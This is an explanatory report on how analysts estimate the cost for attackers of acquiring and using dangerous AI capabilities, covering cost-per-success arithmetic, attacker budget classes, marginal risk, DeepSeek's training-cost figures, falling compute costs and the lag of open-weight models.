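# What dangerous AI capabilities cost to acquire and use, and how the estimates are made

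## What goes into a cost estimate

AI systems can write propaganda, search software for flaws, answer questions about biology and help guide drones. Some of these abilities could help a person who wanted to cause serious harm. Governments, AI developers and research institutes try to work out how large the danger is, partly by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to acquire a dangerous AI capability, run it and turn its output into harm. Analysts have made such estimates for propaganda, cyberattacks, biological weapons and drones. Legislators have also written sums of money and amounts of computing into law to identify the AI models that need extra care.

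Many published figures cover only part of the total cost. Querying a chatbot once, training the model behind it and completing an attack cost very different amounts, but any of these amounts may appear in a headline as "the cost".

### Why analysts ask about cost

Cost limits who can attempt a harm and how often. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early forecast of how AI would change attacks, describes three effects of lower costs: more people can attack, those who already could can attack more often, and some targets become worth attacking for the first time. Its example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to a particular victim. The tailoring takes research and writing, so software that does part of either makes spear phishing possible for more people.

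Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put similar reasoning into a multiplication:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Lower cost mainly increases the number of attackers and the number of attempts. AI can also affect the other terms, and its overall effect is called uplift, meaning how much better, faster or more cheaply a person can do a harmful task with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues distinguish "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a better chance that each attack works) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims come within reach). No single factor accounted for most of the added risk across their nine models of cyberattacks. They also asked nine security experts to estimate uplift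 for one type of attack, and the answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. Knowing that an attack costs $10,000 is therefore a weak basis for predicting how many people will carry it out, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

A rougher method sorts attackers by how much they can spend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses five classes of attacker that the research organisation RAND drew up in 2024 for thinking about the theft of AI models.

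| Class of operation | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| Professional, opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| Organised crime and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
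| Standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states |

An analyst who knows the total cost of an attack can use this table to make a first estimate of who could attempt it. But budget is not the only factor. A disgruntled employee is in the same class as a criminal syndicate, despite having far less money, because the employee already has access to the organisation's systems.

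Whether a group attacks also depends on what it expects to gain, not just on whether it can afford the attack. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, imagine ranking all the small groups that have some motive for, say, a chemical attack by how much each would gain from it after costs. Most would lose more than they gained, so they do nothing. If the cost falls, every group's net gain rises, and for some it becomes positive. The argument needs only a few such groups. Cheaper AI also helps the police and the army, which raises the attacker's costs again. Chan and colleagues think this effect is smaller for such attacks, because states mostly lack sensors in the right places and jurisdiction over the culprits, and cheaper AI supplies neither. They are less sure about cybersecurity, where the same tools let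 defenders find and repair flaws.

### Acquisition, operating and complementary costs

Acquisition cost is the cost of obtaining the capability, whether the attacker trains a model, adapts an existing one, buys access to one, steals one, or downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can copy and run on their own machines. Operating cost is the cost of using the capability, including computing, staff, infrastructure, and whatever the attacker loses when somebody detects the operation and shuts it down. Complementary cost is spending on everything the harm requires that the AI does not supply, such as a laboratory, materials, skilled people or a means of delivery. It also includes buying practical skill that comes only from doing the work, which a person may lack even when following perfect written instructions.

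The full cost is the sum of these three costs, including what was spent on failed attempts. Their proportions vary widely by type of harm. The complementary cost may be small for a campaign of false news articles, since text needs little besides accounts to post it from. It is likely to be larger for a weapon, because somebody has to make a physical object.

Besides money, an attack takes time and skill and exposes the attacker to arrest. Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* describes a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible routes to it branching below. The analyst marks each branch with attributes such as its price, the equipment it needs and the risk it carries, and can then look up the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, or the cheapest low-risk attack. These may be different attacks, and which one matters depends on the attacker. Organised criminals can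 pay for expensive attacks and will accept the chance of prison, so a defence that relies only on expense or only on the risk of prison does little against them. Official rating schemes also separate such factors. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rates attacks on protected hardware by elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity.

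Some of these are fairly easy to express in dollars. Analysts can price skilled labour by multiplying the hours a task takes by the going rate for someone qualified to do it. The risk of prison is harder to price, and a group that expects to die in the attack may give it no weight.

### Cost per success

Attempts fail, and the attacker pays for the failures. Let F be the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once however many attempts follow; c the cost of one attempt; p the probability that an attempt succeeds; and n the number of attempts. The total bill is F + nc, and the expected number of successes is np. The expected cost per success is therefore

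(F + nc) / (np)

Acquisition costs mostly belong in F, the fixed cost, and operating costs mostly in c, the cost of each attempt. Complementary costs can belong in either. For example, a laboratory belongs in F, while a batch of materials belongs in c.

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker spends $50,000 on setup and makes 1,000 attempts at $20 each, of which 1% succeed. The total is $70,000 for ten expected successes, or $7,000 each. A journalist who reported that the attack "costs $20" would be giving the cost of one attempt, when the cost per expected success is 350 times higher. The difference also affects who could attempt the attack, because almost anyone can afford $20, but $70,000 exceeds the budget of both one-person classes in RAND's table.

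The formula splits into two parts, F/(np) and c/p, which come to $5,000 and $2,000 here. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses only the second part to compare language models on ordinary tasks. It divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that the attempt produces a correct answer, so the result is infinite for a model that never succeeds. Leaving out F makes sense for a customer who pays by the query, but less sense for an attacker who must first build something, because the attacker's cost per success depends heavily on n. In the invented example, each success costs $52,000 with 100 attempts and $2,500 with 10,000, and the figure approaches $2,000 as the number of attempts grows. A cost per success therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the assumed number of attempts.

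Some attackers want a single success and will stop when they get it. At a 1% success rate, they need 1/p = 100 attempts on average, so their expected cost is F + c/p, which is again $52,000. The actual number of attempts varies widely, and an attacker who can afford exactly 100 has about a 37% chance that all of them fail.

The risk of detection adds to c, the cost of each attempt. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught, with a loss worth $50,000 to the attacker (invented numbers again), that adds $50 to every $20 attempt, and the cost per success rises from $7,000 to $12,000. In this example the risk of detection costs more than the computing, but an estimate based only on a cloud-computing bill would leave it out.

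The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, as Erol and colleagues do in theirs, but real attempts often are not. A success rate of 1% might mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of working on any target, or that attempts always work on one target in a hundred and never on the rest. Over many targets, the cost per success is the same in both cases. The difference matters to an attacker who cares about one particular target, because in the second case repeated attempts will never work on a target that resisted the first.

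### Cheaper attempts and likelier successes

AI can lower the cost per success by reducing the total bill or by raising the chance of success, and the limits on these two effects are very different. Suppose AI does one step of the invented operation for free, and that step made up 10% of the total bill. The bill falls from $70,000 to $63,000, and the cost per success falls from $7,000 to $6,300. Automating a step cannot save more than the step used to cost. Even if all 1,000 attempts were free, the fixed $50,000 would remain, and each success would still cost $5,000.

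Suppose instead that AI doesn't change the total cost but raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%. The same $70,000 then produces 50 successes, and the cost of each falls fivefold, to $1,400. The attacker could pay $300 for each of these attempts instead of $20 without paying more per success than before.

Erol and colleagues found this pattern in harmless work. They priced problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, allowing a human expert to step in wherever that was cheaper. A correct answer cost $15.33 on average with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with a very low price per token (the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, by which companies bill for language model use). It cost $2.03 with o3-mini, which works through problems at length and has a higher price per token. The small model cost more per correct answer because its attempts nearly always failed. Both models are now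 old and prices have changed, but the same reasoning still applies.

The fivefold gain is also limited because most attacks are chains of steps, and p is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. AI that makes the 20% step certain raises the overall chance to 5%, but AI that makes the 50% step certain raises it only to 2%. Murray and colleagues break attacks into steps for this sort of reason, since an AI system can do very well at a step that was never the obstacle. Evidence about the hardest step is therefore more useful in a cost estimate than evidence about the most automated one.

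### Marginal risk

An attacker who cannot use a particular AI model can usually try something else, such as a search engine, an older program, a hired specialist or a rival company's model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore assesses open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add beyond what an attacker could already do with other available tools. The paper criticizes much of the literature for showing that a model could help with something harmful without examining whether Wikipedia could help just as much.

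Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk from open models. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but meant they could not show increased risk on their own.

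The size of the margin depends on how much the alternative costs and how much skill it takes, not just on whether one exists. People could produce fake sexual images of real individuals with Photoshop long before image-generating AI. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open models added considerable risk in this case, because once somebody has adapted a model to depict a particular person, people with no editing skill can make the images.

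Erol and colleagues offer a way to calculate this, which they devised for assessing the economic value of AI. They count hiring a human expert as one of the options and take the price of the cheapest option as the real cost of the job. A new model's contribution is the amount by which it lowers that minimum. Suppose, in the invented example, that a criminal freelancer could deliver the same result for $9,000 per success. AI at $7,000 then saves the attacker $2,000. If the freelancer charged $6,000, the AI would save nothing. The comparison varies by attacker, however. Chan and colleagues point out that looking for a human expert can bring a would-be attacker to the attention of the police. Someone who cannot safely hire the freelancer does not have the $9,000 option, and may be able to attack only with the AI's help.

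The choice of comparison has become contentious now that the alternatives to an AI model include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI (such as one limited to 2023 technology) from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined AI companies' safety policies as of October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published one, and at least six of those policies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a company might relax its safeguards because a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The companies reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another.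 But Williams and colleagues observe that a company can rarely be sure how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work, and that an attacker may do more with two models together than with either alone.

A deeper objection is that an increase in risk can be called marginal and still mean a great deal of harm. If an attack would kill a million people, a model that raises the yearly probability of that attack by a tenth of a percentage point adds 1,000 expected deaths a year (the numbers are invented). The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues by analogy that a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic isn't excused by the existence of another laboratory that is just as careless. The post adds that a developer can make the marginal risk of each step as small as it likes by taking smaller steps more often.

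Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each new model is approved because it seems tolerable for it to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after fifteen releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of total risk before measuring how much each model adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open-weight models. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

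The marginal comparison is still useful, because without it an analyst cannot tell what a model changes. Williams and colleagues also note that absolute risk is much harder to measure, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. But given these objections, a marginal estimate should state its baseline and the baseline's date, and somebody has to monitor the total risk as well. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

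### Cost-effectiveness for the attacker and for a restriction

"Cost-effective" has two meanings in this field. For an attacker, it means harm done per dollar spent. For a restriction, such as a ban on releasing a model's weights or a duty to guard them, it means harm prevented per dollar of burden on everyone the restriction affects. An attack can be very cost-effective while a restriction aimed at it is not, usually because attackers can switch to their next-best option.

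In a further step of the invented example, ten attackers have $70,000 each, and every success does $100,000 of damage. With AI at $7,000 per success, they cause $10 million of damage, or about $14 for each dollar they spend. A restriction that removes the AI model costs legitimate users $4 million in lost work. If the attackers all gave up, the restriction would prevent $2.50 of damage for each dollar it costs legitimate users. If they all hire the freelancer at $9,000 per success instead, each can still afford nearly eight successes, and the restriction prevents only about $2.2 million of damage, or 55 cents per dollar. Some attackers will have no freelancer to hire, so the true figure lies between the two, and an analyst who wants to defend the restriction has to find out how many attackers are in that position.

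The burden of a restriction is at least as hard to estimate as the harm it is meant to prevent. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of an open release against its marginal risk, and that it leaves out what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection against ordinary hackers to require little of an AI company beyond good practice, but they expect protection against the most capable states to restrict researchers' travel and communication and slow their work. Restrictions can also reduce safety. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open models reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, because outside researchers can modify them freely and study their inner workings, and because they make the public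 more aware of what AI can do. The post also acknowledges that openness helps outsiders make AI more capable in general, which it considers probably harmful on balance. An estimate should include both effects, although neither has an established monetary value.

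## DeepSeek's training bill and what it left out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight language model, DeepSeek-V3, and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. A month later the company released R1, a second model built on the first, and the American stock market fell sharply. Headlines put the cost of training the model at about $6 million. That sum is within the budget RAND assigns to a standard state operation, so an analyst estimating who could train a dangerous model from scratch needs to know which expenses the sum includes.

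### Hours multiplied by rent

DeepSeek (2024) counted the GPU-hours it spent on training and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 each. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU) running for one hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | What the model learns | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | To predict text, from 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
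| Context extension | To handle much longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | To respond in ways people prefer | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pre-training took about 54 days.

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours by applying standard formulas to the model's size and the amount of training text. Some other developers' totals are of the same order of magnitude. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million for Apertus-70B, both on more powerful chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 took far more, at 30.84 million hours. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes V3's efficiency to better algorithms, including a design that uses only 37 billion of the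 model's 671 billion parameters for each token.

The price is less certain than the hours, and each extra dollar of hourly rent adds $2.8 million to the bill. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumes cheaper computing and so estimates $2.9 million for nearly the same amount of work.

DeepSeek said its figure covers only the official training run and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much that part matters.) Because the figure is chip-hours multiplied by rent, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of obtaining the training text.

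### What outsiders think DeepSeek spent

The best-known outside estimate is *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis. It covers what the company owned rather than one training run. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021, and the two still share staff and computers. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. It put DeepSeek's investment in GPUs at more than $500 million, its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million. OODA Loop's summary of the same analysis gives $1.3 billion for the servers. SemiAnalysis also counted about 150 employees and repeated a claim that DeepSeek offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

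Patel and colleagues refer readers to their firm's own model of the chip market for details of the chip count. Their estimates are an outsider's inferences, and DeepSeek has not published accounts to check them against. The totals also don't show what V3 cost, because the same chips are used for High-Flyer's trading, for answering customers' queries and for training other models, and they will keep working after V3 is obsolete. Patel and colleagues' criticism of the $6 million headline doesn't depend on these totals, though. They say that treating that figure as the full cost is like taking one line of a product's bill of materials for the price of the whole product, and they add that one innovation in V3, a way of saving memory when the model runs, took a team several months to develop. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates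 for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

DeepSeek gave a second figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company put the cost of training R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, at $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour. According to the cost table in the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train a precursor called R1-Zero ($202,000) and about 80 hours to train R1 itself ($82,000). Preparing training examples cost another $10,000.

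The $294,000 figure for R1 covers even less than the $5.6 million figure for V3. R1 is V3 with further training, and the $294,000 leaves out both the V3 run and preliminary experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of making R1 at $300,000 in its subheading, although the article itself adds the $6 million for V3. CTV News compared the $294,000, which covers only the last stage of R1's training, with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "foundational model training" had cost his company much more than $100 million.

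In January 2025, before DeepSeek had said how much computing R1 took, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis inferred that the company had more chips than it admitted to. DeepSeek later reported in its R1 table that it had used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. If the table is accurate, the final runs didn't require any undisclosed chips, but the table doesn't show how much computing went into experiments.

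### Chips, staff and energy

The most detailed public breakdown of training costs covers American models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, prices training in three ways. The first adds the value the hardware loses during the final run to the cost of the electricity it uses. The second multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, as DeepSeek did. Its results are about twice as high as the first method's on average, because large developers usually own their chips or rent them on private terms. The third covers a model's whole development, including experiments and researchers' pay. Cottier and colleagues applied it to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra.

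By the third method, computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff share is the least certain. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed on each model's paper, assumed for most models that a typical contributor had spent a fifth of their working time on that model, and valued a full year's work at about $330,000, including equity. Without equity, staff made up at most a third of the cost. At $330,000 each, DeepSeek's 150 or so employees would cost about $50 million a year, or nine times the rent for V3's training run. DeepSeek's real payroll is unknown and may be much smaller.

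Even this method leaves things out. Cottier and colleagues did not count the purchase of training data or the data centre around the servers.

### Amortised and up-front cost

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, and also that OpenAI's hardware for the job cost $800 million. The first is an amortised cost, which charges a training run only for the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. The second is the up-front cost of acquiring the machines. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of about 28% a year. Their formula is approximately

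amortised cost = value of one chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start, before the value has fallen.

If each of the 2,048 chips that trained V3 cost $40,000, an assumed price that includes its share of the servers and cables, the whole cluster would cost $82 million to buy. The training run used 2,788,000 chip-hours, or 318 chip-years, so its amortised cost would be about $4.1 million plus electricity. That is fairly close to DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million. It is also a twentieth of the purchase price, the same ratio as for GPT-4.

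The amortised figure suits a company that will keep using the chips. A group that had to buy a cluster for one run, and could not resell it, would pay closer to the $82 million. Renting would avoid that expense, but the group would have to find a provider willing to rent it 2,000 chips for two months.

### Experiments

Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and some attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. Counting the whole development raises their estimate of GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to $90 million.

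Epoch AI later estimated a much larger ratio for OpenAI as a whole. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to smaller trial runs, basic research and generating artificial training data. Epoch AI took the overall spending from reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times*, and estimated spending on the final runs separately. It also cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, and reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026.

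The two ratios are compatible, because a company's yearly research budget also pays for future models and for ideas that never reach a product. Multiplying V3's $5.6 million by 1.2 to 4 gives $6.7 million to $22 million, and multiplying it by ten gives $56 million. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows which is closer to the true figure, and none of these sums includes staff costs.

### The first developer, a follower and one more run

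A group developing a model like V3 before anyone had shown how would have to pay for the research, including the ideas that failed. Its costs would be closer to SemiAnalysis's totals for DeepSeek as a whole than to the training bill. Those totals add up to about $2.5 billion, more than the $1 billion budget of the top class in RAND's table.

A follower pays much less than the original developer. Epoch AI argues that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek made this easier by publishing V3's design. Earlier models provide some evidence for the discount. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and that two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of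 the price. But a follower still needs engineers, data and some trial runs of its own. DeepSeek reported no unrecoverable failures in V3's training, which a less experienced team could not count on. The $7 million to $22 million range, plus salaries, is a reasonable first guess at what a follower of V3 would pay at 2024 prices.

The $5.6 million is best read as an estimate of what one more run would cost someone who already has the cluster, the team, the data and a working recipe. DeepSeek was in that position, and at most a few dozen other companies are. The figure may not matter at all to an attacker, since anyone can download V3's weights without training anything, as the next section describes.

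### Why a capability gets cheaper while the leaders move ahead

All these costs fall over time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They separate two causes. Hardware price performance is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. In their notation, a developer invests i dollars and obtains a computing budget b = f_h(i), which yields performance p = f_a(b). Performance therefore depends on money through both functions:

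p = f_a(f_h(i))

As either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given amount of money buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The access effect lets more people reach an existing capability, while the performance effect helps everyone, including the developers who already spend the most.

For example, suppose one developer can spend $100 million and another $1 million, and that costs fall threefold every year (invented numbers). In a little over four years, the smaller developer will be able to afford a new and dangerous capability that costs $100 million today. By then, the larger developer's $100 million will buy what would cost $10 billion today, so the larger developer may have found something more dangerous.

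This gives governments some warning. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many groups the "critical period". They suggest using it to build defences, for instance by having the strongest models find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this will work everywhere, because attack may be much easier than defence in fields such as biotechnology. They also note that the biggest spenders may not always reach a dangerous capability first, since a specialised biological model might aid weapons work without needing much computing to train.

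The basic model assumes that everybody gets the same efficiency gains and that budgets stay constant. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead. They can also end that lead for a particular AI model by releasing its weights.

### Whether cheap models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the leaders' advantage to shrink even if they keep outspending everyone else. A "meek" model is their term for one with a limited computing budget. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes their main calculation. Two developers start by spending $1,000. One raises its spending 3.6-fold every year, while the other never spends more than $1,000 on training but still benefits from better chips and algorithms.

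The calculation compares the two models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as computing grows, but with diminishing returns. If C is the effective computing behind a model, counting better algorithms as extra computing, the gap between the two is

A × C_meek^(−α) − A × C_frontier^(−α)

where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap widens at first, as the richer developer pulls ahead, and then closes because little loss remains for either to remove. The brief concludes that restricting access to chips may not be enough, and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

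Pilz and colleagues had already allowed for something like this, noting that software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has little left to gain. The disagreement is about how many capabilities resemble digit-reading. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on this point is limited. Their data on commercial models with fixed budgets show rapid convergence, but these data are sparse, according to the brief, and standard tests have a maximum score, so all models' scores would converge near the top anyway. The calculation also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of text, and it might not hold for models that learn from artificial data or by competing with opponents.

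*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, proves that two developers' results on any performance measure with an upper limit must converge, however unequal their budgets, provided that both developers' effective computing keeps growing exponentially. Results on a measure without a limit converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, and some common measures grow faster than that.

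The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a cheap model appears to be catching up with an expensive one. Suppose a task consists of separate steps that must all be done correctly, and the cheap model fails on 1% of steps while the expensive one fails on 0.1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time. Some years later, the cheap model fails on 0.1% of steps and the expensive one on 0.001%. They now succeed 99% and 99.99% of the time, so the gap has nearly closed. But the longest task that each can finish half the time has grown from 69 to 693 steps for the cheap model, and from 693 to about 69,300 for the expensive one. By that measure, the expensive model's lead has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold.

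Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous capabilities. In some cases, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level, such as being able to automate a phishing campaign or guide a novice through key steps towards a weapon. Cheap models will eventually pass that level, and a better model adds little beyond it. In other cases, the harm depends on things that have no obvious ceiling or that vary with the opponent, such as the number of targets attacked, the speed of exploitation and the ability to adapt to active defenders. In those cases, the largest spenders may stay ahead.

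"Eventually" may mean a long time. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computing. If better chips and algorithms together made computing four times as effective each year, a developer on a fixed budget would need more than three years for each halving. The gap may still be widening in the meantime.

### How fast algorithms improve

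The timing depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the computing needed for a capability falls by a factor g each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $100 million ÷ g^t after t years. The last column below shows when the cost reaches $1 million, RAND's limit for organised crime.

| Computing needed falls each year by | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Years until $1 million |
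|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $50 million | $12.5 million | 6.6 |
| 3x | $33 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 |
| 6x | $17 million | $0.46 million | 2.6 |
| 10x | $10 million | $0.1 million | 2.0 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of about 2x to 6x a year for efficiency gains, based on a 2024 study that is already somewhat old. A central estimate of about 3x is common. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 figure of 2.83x, or a doubling every eight months. Patel and colleagues mention higher estimates of 4x, and say that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, believes the gain could be 10x.

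*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests the rate more directly, by finding later models that match the abilities of earlier leading ones with less computing. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the median rate was about 10x a year. The paper had few such pairs of models and calls the method "quite unreliable". The 2x to 6x range is a better basis for planning than that median, but the true rate could be higher than 6x.

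Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3x a year. Combined with the 3x yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of the $100 million run to about $1.7 million after three years, compared with $3.7 million with better algorithms alone. The same paper warns that algorithms could improve faster if AI takes over part of AI research.

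A constant rate may also be wrong for small budgets. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as the amount of computing grows. Josephson and his colleagues found something similar when they tested improvements on a small model. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the computing needed by a factor of about 3.5, whereas published estimates for the transformer at large scale range from 10 to 50. Their experiments were small, and they classified many of the improvements based on the literature instead of testing them at several sizes. But if they are right, costs may fall quickly from $100 million to a few million and more slowly after that,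 because a developer with less computing gets less from the best algorithms.

The table also covers only computing. If an original $100 million consisted of $40 million for staff and $60 million for computing, three years of costs falling threefold annually would cut the computing to $2.2 million and leave the staff cost unchanged. A later developer can avoid much of that $40 million by copying published methods, but it still has to pay people who can make them work.

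## Getting a model without training it

An attacker can get a capable model without paying to train one from scratch by downloading an open-weight model, training a copy on another model's answers, or stealing weights that a developer keeps private. Downloading is the cheapest option, and theft yields the best model. In all three cases the attacker still has to pay for computers to run the model, which is most of the expense with an open-weight model.

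### Downloading an open-weight model

Acquiring a model with public weights costs close to nothing. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and that anyone can download the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a more restrictive licence. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot and that large products must carry its branding, but internal use is exempt. Licence terms would do little to deter a criminal, and anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards for far less than the model cost to train.

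The strongest models are closed, so anyone who downloads a model gets a weaker one. Analysts usually express the difference as a lag in months. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule shortens the lag by counting open models as level whenever the uncertainty in the scores allows it. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

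The true lag may be even longer. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed companies also don't release some of their best models, and the index leaves out any model without enough published results.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already estimated V4-Pro's general lag in May.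 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an October estimate for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model after GLM-5.2.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
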